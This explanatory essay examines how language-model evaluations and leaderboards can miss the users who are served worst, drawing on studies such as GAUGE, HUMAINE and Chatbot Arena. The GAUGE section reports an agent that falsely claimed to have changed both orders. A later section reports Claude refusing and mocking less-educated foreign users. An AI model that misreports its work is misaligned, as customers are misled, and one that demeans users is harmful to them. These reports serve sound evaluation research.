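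Kirk and colleagues compare panels by mean rating, which they acknowledge assumes that people use scores alike. They got similar results when they repeated the comparison using the share of conversations in which a participant chose a model after being shown it, a measure that doesn't depend on how anyone uses the slider. This is reassuring about their population averages, but it doesn't show whether the people who gave the lowest ratings were badly served.

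### What the usual repairs remove

The most common fix is to *standardise* each user's ratings by subtracting that user's mean over the models and dividing by that user's standard deviation. This removes differences in how generously or strictly users rate, but it also removes any sign that every model serves a user badly, because each user's standardised scores average zero. If we again divide all of users 9 and 10's ratings by ten, their standardised scores don't change.

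Standardising gives odd results even with the original ratings. User 10 gives B its lowest rating, 60, but the standardised score is +0.93, the second highest of the ten after user 9's. B's standardised scores are high for these two users because A is so bad for them.

Users who give every model the same rating have no standardised score, because their standard deviation is zero. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) had this problem in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* when they standardised the importance ratings that Kirk and colleagues' participants had given to seven qualities of an answer. They had to exclude 33 of 1,396 people from those analyses. Standardising was reasonable there because they wanted to know each person's relative priorities, and they also reported the absolute ratings.

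A milder version adjusts only the average. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to predict how a particular user would rate an answer. One of its corrections shifts the predictions for one kind of task, such as travel planning, to match the user's average rating on other kinds of task. This helps if the judge has misestimated how strict the user is, but it hides a real difference if the assistant is worse at planning that user's travel than at other tasks.

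Replacing ratings with ranks discards the size of every difference and makes the result depend on which other models are included. In the ten-user example, ranking models by the number of comparisons won puts A ahead of B by 16 to 12. If we add three poor models that every user rates 45, 40 and 35, B beats them for all ten users, but A loses to them for users 9 and 10. B then leads by 42 to 40, even though no user has changed their rating of A or B. Standardised scores also depend on which other models are included, and adding the same three cuts A's lead in mean standardised score from 0.41 to 0.09.

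A *win rate against a fixed baseline model* stays the same when other models join the leaderboard, but it depends heavily on the baseline. With C as the baseline, B wins for all ten users and A for eight, so B ranks first. With B as the baseline, A wins 80% of the votes and B only ties with itself, so A ranks first. This win rate, like any other, can't show whether every model serves a user badly.

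Better statistics can't remove this dependence on other models. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that people's orders of preference alone can't support a satisfactory collective ranking of three or more options, and Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person feels, on that person's private scale, doesn't help. As Blackorby and Bossert set out the results, without comparisons between people no rule can meet all of these conditions for every possible set of ratings:

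- It produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- It puts one model above another if every user prefers it.
- It treats all users alike.
- It ranks any two models using only the ratings of those two.

Standardising ratings and converting them to ranks both give up the last condition. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that each of the most widely studied methods for combining people's preferences over uncertain outcomes is equivalent to adding up utilities measured in some common unit. An evaluator who standardises is still comparing people, because they treat one standard deviation of user 1's ratings as worth the same as one of user 10's.

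*Anchored questions* are meant to make the scale mean the same thing to everyone. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a single reference answer isn't guaranteed to be enough, and recommend fixing both ends of the scale by showing every rater a best and a worst possible answer. This can work for translation, where raters may accept one version as correct and another as plainly wrong, but it doesn't work for a story, because people disagree about what the best one would be.

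Even when everyone accepts the anchors, the method gives each person's best answer the same value. A correct dosage for a sick child then counts no more than a correct pub quiz answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about adaptive preferences, in which people adjust their wishes to what they can get. Someone used to being misunderstood might rate a mediocre answer as highly as others rate an excellent one.

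### Satisfied but not served

Ratings can also misrepresent how good the service was. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this on customer-service agents, AI systems that can look up and change a customer's order or booking. Another language model played the customer, with one of six personalities, such as impatient or anxious. After each conversation, the researchers checked whether the agent had completed the task, mainly by comparing the shop's or airline's records with what they should have been.

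Three annotators read 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcome and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated 5 or higher (57.5%) and in 63 of the 110 they rated lower (57.3%), so their satisfaction did not indicate whether the agent had done its job.

Careless rating is an unlikely explanation, because the annotators agreed closely with one another. Their ratings of clarity, respect and helpfulness predicted success no better than their satisfaction ratings did. In one conversation, the customer asked the agent to change all pending T-shirt orders. The agent left one order unchanged but said it had made both changes, and it received an average satisfaction rating of 5.5.

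Only 40 conversations were rated satisfying, so the true failure rate among them could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 71%, and a modest link between satisfaction and success remains possible. The ratings also came from annotators who read simulated chats, couldn't see the records, and were told to rate how it felt to be served. A real customer would eventually notice that the wrong T-shirt had arrived. The result therefore applies best to ratings given right after a conversation, before the user can check the outcome, which is when chatbots usually ask for them.

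Bodhwani and colleagues found something similar in mathematics tutoring, where 12 of the 31 conversations that people rated 8 or more out of 10 ended in a wrong answer. They tested that figure against a 20% limit instead of the failure rate for all tutoring conversations, so the result shows that satisfied users are often mistaken, but not that satisfaction is unrelated to correctness.

The agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical simulated customers, but the two groups' satisfaction, as rated by an AI judge, differed by 1.2 points on the seven-point scale. A worst-group score based on satisfaction would rank one group as worse served, despite the equal success rates.

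Leximin or a lower-tail mean applied to such ratings would find the users who felt worst treated but could miss those whose orders went wrong. Where a task has a checkable result, an evaluator can use each user's success rate as a second kind of utility. Success rates have a true zero and the same units for everyone, so even the Gini coefficient is valid. They still aren't perfectly comparable between users, because some ask harder questions and some lose more when the answer is wrong.

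People care about more than their own success and satisfaction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. In the example, most say yes, but their answers don't show whether such a model would be good overall.

### Matters of taste

An obvious objection to *GAUGE* is that many requests, such as the wedding speech, have no right answer to check. If the person who wanted a funny speech laughs at it, that is probably the best evidence that they find it funny. Wang and colleagues point out that a short recommendation can satisfy one user and disappoint another who wanted detailed steps. Neither user is mistaken. Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of experience, and recommend checking both experience and success.

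Some evidence suggests that ratings reflect personal taste. Chen and colleagues found that when participants asked for shorter answers in written feedback, their ratings depended less on length, even if they had made the request in an earlier conversation. People also differed consistently in how much length mattered to them. But length, formatting and refusals were at least as strongly linked to ratings as the study's text-based measures of the qualities in the survey. Taste explains part of this link, but readers may also be mistaking long, tidy answers for informed ones.

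Wang and colleagues compared predictions with 90 users' actual ratings of 6,474 replies. Judges given no information about the user reached a correlation of at most 0.21, while one given the user's history reached 0.36. A much simpler method that reused scores from the user's history reached 0.33, so much of the improvement may reflect how the user tends to score rather than individual taste.

The reply is convincing about each user's own preferences. If user 9 prefers B's speech to A's, no one else can correct them. But the minimum and leximin also require user 9's 65 and user 1's 65 to represent equal satisfaction, and that doesn't follow. A more practical question, such as "Would you give this speech as it stands?", requires less comparability between users. Two people can understand it in much the same way even if they disagree completely about what makes a speech good, and an evaluator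 who counts the people who say no needs no other comparison between them.

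## How much do users disagree about which model is best?

In the ten-user example, eight users prefer model A and two prefer model B. Mean utility would be 83.5 if each user used their favourite, compared with 74 if all ten used A. If users 9 and 10 had instead rated A, B and C at 30, 20 and 10, they would rank the models in the same order as everyone else, but none of the three would serve them well.

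These problems have different remedies. If users want different models, separate rankings for different kinds of user would help. If every model serves one group worse, that group's ranking looks the same as everyone else's, so only better models would help. Researchers can't detect this second problem from votes between pairs of models, so they have to test how good the answers are for each group.

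### Personal rankings on Chatbot Arena

Gârbacea and colleagues looked for the first problem by ranking models separately for each of 115 voters. Each voter had cast at least 25 votes in an early set of Chatbot Arena data, which covered 20 models from 2023. The researchers computed the rankings with both the Bradley-Terry model and Elo ratings. In Elo, every model starts at 1,000 points, and each vote moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points for a surprising result. They then compared each voter's rankings with those from everybody's votes using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ.

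| Correlation with the global ranking | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean over users | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Lowest and highest user | −0.55 and 0.75 | −0.32 and 0.90 |
| Users with a statistically significant correlation | 9.6% | 42.6% |

Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single global leaderboard misleads people who are choosing a model. They suggest that Bradley-Terry ratings capture individual preferences that Elo ratings smooth towards the aggregate, so users may disagree more than the Elo figure implies.

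That explanation doesn't fit how the personal scores were calculated. A personal Elo rating uses only one person's votes and starts every model at the same 1,000 points, so smoothing would pull the models towards a tie, not towards the global order. If people's votes had nothing to do with the global ranking, the Elo correlations would also average about zero. They average 0.43, so the votes reflect the common ranking to a fair degree, and Bradley-Terry failed to recover it.

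The most likely reason is that each user cast too few votes. The average user in the study submitted 59 prompts. Each vote compares two models, so that user saw each of the 20 models about six times, and a user with 25 votes saw each model two or three times. Bradley-Terry works badly with so little data. If a model wins all of its few votes, the score that makes those votes most probable is infinite. A model that wins 80% of its votes in the long run has about a one in four chance of winning six out of six, and a better than even chance of winning two out of two or three out of three. When several models have infinite scores, their order depends on how the software handles them. Elo avoids this because, with the settings used here, a single vote can move a model's score by at most 32 points. However, the fall from 0.43 to 0.04 on the same votes is so large that an error in the calculation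 is also possible.

The Elo figure is hard to interpret too, because the study's significance tests compare it only with zero. The more useful baseline would be the correlation we'd expect if all 115 users had identical preferences and their votes differed only by luck. The paper doesn't report one, but a rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose the 20 models' true win rates are evenly spaced from 25% to 75%, which gives them a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Six votes per model add a random error of about 20 points, so the expected correlation between the true win rates and the ones a single user observes is

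15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

For a user with 25 votes, the random error is about 30 points and the correlation falls to 0.45. Luck in the choice of opponents would lower both figures. The typical user probably cast fewer than 59 votes, because a few very active people (one had 380 prompts) pull up the average. The spread of win rates is a guess, but on these assumptions a correlation of 0.43 isn't far below what we would see if users agreed completely.

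Another result in the paper is better evidence that users really differ. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a program to predict a person's ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average user's ratings for everyone, the program's error was 35% lower for Elo ratings and 12% lower for Bradley-Terry ratings. If the differences between users were pure noise, they wouldn't be predictable from prompts. However, the test included only 18 users, and the researchers chose the program's design by its results on those same 18, which biases the results in its favor. The differences in ratings may also reflect different requests rather than different tastes, since one user asked mainly about history and government while another covered more than 20 topics.

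### Young and old users

Grouping people avoids the problem of having too few votes per person. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. In the study, 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two anonymous models at once. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style. The study collected about 120,000 judgements, five for each comparison, so participants compared only one pair of models on average and nobody has a personal ranking.

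The participants came from 22 overlapping groups. In each country the researchers recruited by age (three bands), ethnicity (four groups) and politics (three affiliations in the US and five in the UK). Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared roughly 130 to 190 times per group, compared with six times per person. A version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties gave each language model a base score plus adjustments for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. Estimating all the adjustments together helps attribute a preference to the right trait when, for example, young participants also lean towards one party.

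Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among older users in both countries and first overall.

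Some of this movement is due to chance, especially in the lower half of the table, where many models' scores are too close to separate. But chance should affect the rankings by ethnicity and politics at least as much as those by age, because those traits divide the participants into more groups. The shift of 1.3 places for ethnicity is therefore a rough upper limit on the effect of chance, and most of the larger shift for age is probably real.

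How much the disagreement matters in practice depends on whose ranking people follow. A British user over 55 who followed young Americans' ranking would get the model their own age group ranked tenth, but one who followed the overall ranking would get the model their age group ranked first. Prolific's *Product Updates* reported in December 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro led the table, that age was still the largest source of disagreement. The top models did consistently well across groups, though, and the others varied more. People who pick the leading model therefore probably lose less by ignoring age than the average shift suggests.

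Participants called a tie in 65% of judgements about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgements about the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be equally safe or that ordinary conversations don't test these qualities. The second explanation seems more likely, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information and common subjects included sport and cooking. With so many ties, we can learn little from the trust ratings about whether groups differ.

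Older people also declared more ties. The share of ties for overall winner rose from 9.7% among 18- to 34-year-olds to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over, and the share for task performance and reasoning rose from 32% to 39%. Petrova and colleagues think older users found it harder to tell the models apart. Participants had only one button for a tie, so we can't tell whether older people found both answers good or both poor.

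Readers can compare models across all 22 groups on Prolific's *Leaderboards* page, and Prolific's *HUMAINE* page points to an app with results by demographic group and by task. SEAL Showdown, Arena's rival, has a more international set of voters, but Scale AI's technical report ranks the models only for all voters combined. According to the report, about 32% of them live in Asia, 25% in North America and 20% in Europe, and 65% of prompts are in English. Only 5.1% of users have no more than a high school education, and only 7.4% are 55 or older. If older Showdown users differ from younger ones as HUMAINE's participants do, their preferences would barely affect the pooled ranking.

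### Long answers and short ones

People also disagree about how much they want to read. On Showdown, answers about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often part of a word) longer than their rival won 67% of the time, and answers about 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI treats this as a bias and subtracts the estimated effect of length from the scores. With that correction alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from first place to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. The correction is the same for every voter, so it can't distinguish people who want long answers from people who mistake length for quality.

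Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, take the opposite view and treat length as a legitimate matter of taste. Their leaderboard lets a reader state a preference and ranks the models accordingly. A small reward model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and decides which fits the stated preference better. The test uses 522 real requests on everyday and creative subjects. These are the ranks of six of the 12 models:

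| Model | No stated preference | Detailed answers | Concise answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7 | 11 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 12 | 12 | 1 |

Kendall's τ between the detailed and concise rankings is −0.83, so about nine in ten pairs of models swap order. This shows that the models' usual answers differ greatly in length and that the reward model's scores follow the stated preference. It doesn't measure how many people hold either preference, because no users ranked these models. The 12 models also wrote their answers without being told what the reader wanted. Someone who likes short answers could ask DeepSeek-R1 to be brief, which might remove much of its disadvantage.

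Jia and colleagues analysed 10,794 votes by real users on LMArena, all on requests where taste matters more than technical accuracy. GPT-4o read each pair of answers and proposed reasons for preferring either one. When the researchers sorted these reasons by meaning, those favouring the winning answers looked no different from those favouring the losing answers. Reward models trained in the ordinary way, with no stated preference, predicted only 59% to 69% of the votes correctly.

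Jia and colleagues conclude that users have no common standard for such requests. But the reasons attributed to voters were GPT-4o's guesses, and the same person can want a detailed travel plan and a short birthday message. Many choices may also have been close to random. Two annotators who checked 50 of the votes found both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. Disagreement about which of two acceptable answers is better can change a leaderboard even if no user is badly served.

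Some people use several models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mainly through technology forums and professional networks. Of the 170 who gave full details of their use, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. Satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not differ significantly, but people gave different reasons for choosing each, such as ChatGPT's interface and Claude's answer quality. Each person rated only the assistants they had used recently, so equal satisfaction doesn't mean that the assistants would suit the same people. The respondents were also unusually keen users, and about 80% used AI chat daily.

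### Users whom every model serves worse

Researchers can test whether a model gives one group worse answers by asking it the same question with different descriptions of the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. The biographies varied in education, command of English and country of origin. The questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, and also asked every question without a biography as a control.

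On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and non-native English speakers, and the drop was largest for users who were both. The results were weaker on SciQ, where Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users but GPT-4's small decline could have been chance. Among highly educated users, country mattered little for GPT-4 and Llama, but Claude did worse for Iranians on both sets of questions.

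On TruthfulQA, every model was less accurate for the same people, but refusals differed between models. Claude declined to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control. The other two models refused these users no more often than the control (0.03% for GPT-4 and 1.8% for Llama). Claude was also often condescending when it refused less educated users, and it sometimes mocked the way they might speak. Less educated foreign users would therefore have had a good reason to prefer GPT-4. This shows that a group can be worse off under every model tested and still have the most to gain from choosing the right one.

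Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer two possible causes, neither of which the experiment tested. The training data may contain prejudices against non-native speakers. Human raters who know little about a subject may also have rewarded answers that confirmed their beliefs, which would teach a model to give less accurate answers to people who seem less informed.

Few people give a biography before asking a science question, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues argue that this set-up is becoming more realistic as assistants such as ChatGPT store details about their users. A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these are caricatures that may exaggerate the effect.

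Later tests have had mixed results. *Who's Asking?* (2025) found that three Claude models answered factual questions less accurately for users presented as having a basic reading level than for advanced readers. The effect was strongest in the Sonnet models, which sometimes sent these users to simpler material instead of answering. Sceptical, credulous and hostile users also got less accurate answers on two of the question sets.

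*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) added ten personas, such as a professor, to questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini, barely changed for the larger of OpenAI's two open models, and fell for some others. The smaller open model lost 8.5 points, but it also returned many empty answers, so the personas may not have caused the drop. These differences between models suggest that stating someone's background doesn't lower accuracy in general. The evidence that models treat less educated users worse is stronger for Claude models than for models in general.

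### Dialect and fluency

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) rewrote real requests for writing help at different levels of English fluency. They gave the resulting 190,911 versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Overall, the least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones. Because these were versions of the same requests, the gap can't be due to less fluent writers asking for different things. The models didn't copy spelling mistakes into their answers, but their answers did reflect the vocabulary and organisation of the request.

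*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026) converted standard English into eight varieties typical of second-language speakers and added three levels of typing errors. Combining the two generally lowered model performance more than either did alone. This pattern was clear for questions with a fixed answer but mixed for open-ended tasks, which are closer to much of what people ask chatbots to do.

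Dialect can have a similar effect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rephrased multiple-choice questions in several varieties of English and found that models answered them less accurately on average than the standard English versions. For questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, rephrasing in Singaporean or African American English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 percentage points on a test of yes-or-no questions and by 7 to 20 points on a broad exam.

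Those ranges overstate the harm because they cover only questions the model first got right, where accuracy can only fall. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each version, but only 72 correctly in both. Its overall accuracy is unchanged, yet its accuracy on the questions it first got right falls from 100% to 90%. The lower average accuracy over all questions is better evidence of a gap. That gap varied by model and was generally largest for Gemma-2B, a very small model, so choosing a different model would have helped some dialect speakers.

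Other studies examine the text that models produce. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models and found that they favored standard English when continuing a text, even one written in African American English. The effect was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody". The researchers used examples that annotators considered natural, to reduce the risk that clumsy translation caused the result. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that models explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in African American English. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, the explanations were even simpler, although accuracy fell by only 1%.

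Neither habit clearly serves people worse. Someone who writes in dialect may want a reply in the standard language, especially for a job application, and a simpler explanation may be better. Only the users could judge that, and these studies measured the text of the answers rather than users' opinions of them.

The questions are often artificial as well. De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, points out that most dialect tests use invented or stylised sentences. De Timmerman instead took 100 extracts from recorded conversations and asked models to identify five grammatical features of the dialect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.91 with its reasoning mode on, where 1 means no missed features and no false alarms. A model that recognises the grammar this well is less likely to misread a question, but it won't necessarily answer equally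 well. The studies of fluency and dialect mostly cover open-weight models and smaller or older commercial ones, so we can't infer from them how large the gaps are in the strongest current models.

### Other languages

People who don't use English at all may face larger gaps. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) compared three models with native speakers on reading comprehension in 12 languages. Of the 36 combinations of model and language, only GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian came close to human accuracy. The advantage of English depends on the task. It wasn't any model's best language in this study, but *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) found that English generally gave the most accurate and stable results on legal reasoning, at least for straightforward questions.

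The disadvantage of languages with less training data is more consistent. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of earlier research, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors in Swahili and Burmese. It also describes a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic, one of the country's main languages. The two sets of questions differ in both language and subject, so either could explain the drop.

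Both kinds of difference appear in the comprehension study. A Spanish speaker had reason to choose a different model from an Italian speaker, while all three models scored low for Greek and Japanese speakers.

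## How can the worst-served users be found and measured reliably?

Researchers found most of the gaps described so far because they suspected that age or dialect mattered and collected data on it. An evaluator who wants to know which users a model serves worst may not know which traits to check. Searching through many small groups instead is risky, because their scores are noisy and the lowest score is often low by chance.

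### Choosing what to compare

An evaluator can compare several kinds of unit, and each hides something:

| Unit | Differences it still hides | Practical difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | Between one person's tasks | Few people rate enough answers |
| Demographic group | Between members of the group | People have to disclose the trait |
| Combination of traits | Between members, though fewer | Many combinations contain almost nobody |
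| Language | Between dialects and levels of fluency | Each language needs its own raters |
| Task | Between people doing the same task | Someone has to sort the prompts |
| Phrasing | Everything about users except how they write | Rewritten requests may sound unnatural |

Dividing users into finer groups hides fewer differences between them but leaves less data in each group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, use a diabetes dataset of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 are female, 620 are female and over 80, and only 6 are female, over 80 and Hispanic. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is at most 0.7 percentage points for all the patients, 2 points for the 620 and 20 points for the 6. A quarter of the dataset's 32 combinations of gender,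 age and race have fewer than ten patients. Herlihy and colleagues say that evaluators tend to drop such groups or merge them into an "other" category, so the evaluation can't show whether the system fails them.

Dividing votes by task has the same limit. Jung and colleagues tried sorting Arena prompts into 100 to 600 clusters. More clusters gave more specific topics, but the probability that two models' scores were too close to separate rose almost linearly with the number of clusters. They chose 400, which leaves an average of about 340 votes per cluster, or 13 involving each of the 53 models. With 13 votes, a win rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

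The model minimax-m1 won 138 comparisons in mathematics and lost 30, a win rate more than eight standard errors above its rate elsewhere. With 53 models and 53 broader categories, there are 2,809 pairs of model and category to search through, and chance alone would make the largest deviation about 3.6 standard errors. The mathematics result is therefore almost certainly real, while a deviation of three standard errors would be weak evidence of a real difference.

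### How noise creates inequality

Suppose 100 users all have a true win rate of 50% for some model, and each casts 25 votes. The standard error of each user's observed win rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

Although the model serves everyone equally, the results look unequal:

| Measure | True value | Typical observed value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest user's win rate | 50% | 25% |
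| Mean of the worst-served tenth | 50% | 32% |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.11 |

A Gini coefficient of 0.11 is three times model B's in the ten-user example. Collecting four times as many votes from each user would only halve it.

The same thing happens with groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common measures of the gaps between groups, including the difference between the best and worst group and generalised entropy. Noise inflated all six. For the variance they give an exact formula:

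expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

where a group's sampling variance is the square of its standard error.

The inflation also distorts comparisons between ways of dividing users. Lum and colleagues imagine an evaluator who divides 5,000 people first into 15 age groups and then into 40 language groups. If the model is 90% accurate for everyone and the groups in each division are equal in size, chance alone produces a gap of about 6 percentage points between the best and worst age groups and about 12 between the best and worst languages. The evaluator would wrongly conclude that language was the bigger problem.

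### Subtracting the noise

We can use the formula to estimate the true variance by subtracting an estimate of the average sampling variance from the observed variance. If users' observed win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points and a typical standard error of 10, the true standard deviation is about √(15² − 10²) = 11 points. If the subtraction gives a negative variance, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

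For win rates, the sampling variance is roughly p(1 − p)/n for a user with n votes and a win rate of p. For ratings, the evaluator can estimate this variance from how much each person's ratings of the model vary, which requires at least two per person. A study with a single comparison per person, like most of HUMAINE, can therefore measure groups but can't distinguish real differences between individuals from chance.

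Many analysts use the bootstrap to put an error bar on the variance in performance between groups. They draw new samples at random from their own data, recalculate the variance each time and see how much the result changes. But each new sample adds more noise to what is already in the data. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true performance. Bootstrap intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time never contained it, even when the researchers subtracted the sampling variance once. Subtracting roughly twice as much, to account for both rounds of noise, raised this to more than 99% of the time. When the groups' true performance differed, the intervals contained the true variance 93% to 95% of the time with the double correction, compared with 60% to 68% with the single one.

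They then tested a program that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Without the correction, how many high earners the program identified appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. With the correction, the intervals for these differences included zero, so the data can't settle whether the program treats everyone equally. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, about 15 people.

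### Scoring the worst group on fresh data

Subtracting noise corrects the overall spread but doesn't identify which users are really badly served. A simple check is to split the data at random, choose the worst group using one half, and score that group using the other. In the example of 100 identical users, the user with the lowest win rate on half of their votes will average 50% on the rest.

Splitting the data leaves only half of it for picking the worst group, so the evaluator is more likely to pick the wrong one. Any other group has a higher true score than the worst one, so the split-sample result is too high on average, while the lowest score in the full data is too low. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true minimum. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results uses all the data for scoring.

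### Shrinkage and what it costs small groups

Another remedy moves each group's score towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the group has less data. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*. In its simplest form,

shrunken score = m + w × (y − m), where w = T / (T + S)

Here m is the overall mean, y is the group's observed score, T is the true variance between groups and S is the group's sampling variance. A large group has a small S, so w is close to 1 and its score hardly changes. In a hierarchical model, the evaluator estimates m and T from all the groups together.

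Herlihy and colleagues explain that a group's own mean is right on average but varies a lot from sample to sample. Shrinking it introduces a systematic error, or bias, but reduces noise by more. Jung and colleagues used a related method to smooth win rates in categories with few votes.

The bias falls most heavily on small groups that are badly served. Suppose the overall mean utility is 70, groups' true means have a standard deviation of 5, and utilities within a group have a standard deviation of 20. For a group whose true mean is 50, shrinkage gives these results on average:

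| Users sampled from the group | Standard error of its own mean | Weight on its own mean (w) | Shrunken score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 10 | 20% | 66 |
| 25 | 4 | 61% | 58 |
| 100 | 2 | 86% | 53 |

Shrinkage makes a group of four users that is 20 points below average appear to be only 4 points below. Across all groups of that size, it cuts the typical error from 10 points to about 4.5, but it raises the error from 10 points to 16 for this group, which is the kind an evaluator looking for badly served users is trying to find. *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, a 2024 paper on clinical trials, predicts the same pattern, with more bias in subgroups that differ from the average, so it also assesses those subgroups separately.

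Herlihy and colleagues reduce the problem by pulling each small group's estimated score towards a better target than the overall mean, a score that a regression predicts from the group's age, gender and race. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The regression also includes a term for each combination of traits, with a penalty that keeps these terms small unless the data support them. In their tests, the method was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for small groups.

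Shrinkage can miss a harm that affects one small combination of traits and none of its neighbours. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term *intersectionality* for a problem of this kind, discrimination against Black women that race or gender alone doesn't explain. If only six patients have the combination, the penalty would probably remove most of the evidence of harm. It seems sensible to print the unshrunken mean and the sample size beside every shrunken score, so that a very low mean from a handful of people prompts someone to recruit more of them.

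Shrunken scores also give a misleading picture of the whole distribution. Suppose users' true win rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each observed win rate has a standard error of 10 points:

| Scores used | Standard deviation | Mean of the worst-served tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed | 14 points | 25% |
| True | 10 points | 32% |
| Shrunken | 7 points | 38% |

The observed scores exaggerate inequality, and the shrunken ones understate it. To estimate a lower-tail mean, it is better to estimate the true standard deviation by subtraction and calculate the tail mean from that. This requires assuming a shape for the distribution, which here is a bell curve.

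### Error bars for a quantile

Estimates of quantiles need their own error bars. In a random sample of 100 users, about ten should fall below the population's 10th percentile. The number varies by chance, but it is between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. The 5th-lowest and 17th-lowest utilities in the sample therefore form a 95% confidence interval for the 10th percentile, whatever the distribution's shape.

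Ten users are too few to estimate the 10th percentile of utility reliably. There is a 35% chance that none of them falls below the true 10th percentile, so even the lowest observed utility could be above it. An evaluator needs at least 29 users to be 95% sure of including someone below it.

The interval only covers uncertainty about which users were sampled. If each user's utility comes from a few noisy ratings, the estimated low quantiles will be too low, for the same reason that the lowest win rate was 25% in the earlier example. Collecting more ratings per user will correct this, but adding more users won't.

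### Finding groups nobody has named

The methods so far compare groups that the evaluator has already defined. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead search all possible groups above a chosen size. The evaluator picks a set of attributes Z, such as age, language and prompt length, and a minimum share α of the population. If μ(Z) is the average utility of users with attributes Z, the worst-case score is

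W(α) = the lowest average of μ(Z) in any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of users

The average for the worst-served subpopulation is the lower-tail mean of μ(Z), so it can be calculated without searching through the infinitely many subpopulations. Li and colleagues write the definition for errors, where the worst value is the highest.

The difference from an ordinary lower-tail mean is that μ(Z) averages over people with the same attributes. If Z records only whether someone belongs to the majority or the minority in the ten-user example, model A's scores are:

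| Share of users (α) | Worst-case score, A | Ordinary lower-tail mean, A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 15 | 10 |
| 20% | 15 | 15 |
| 50% | 59.25 | 56 |

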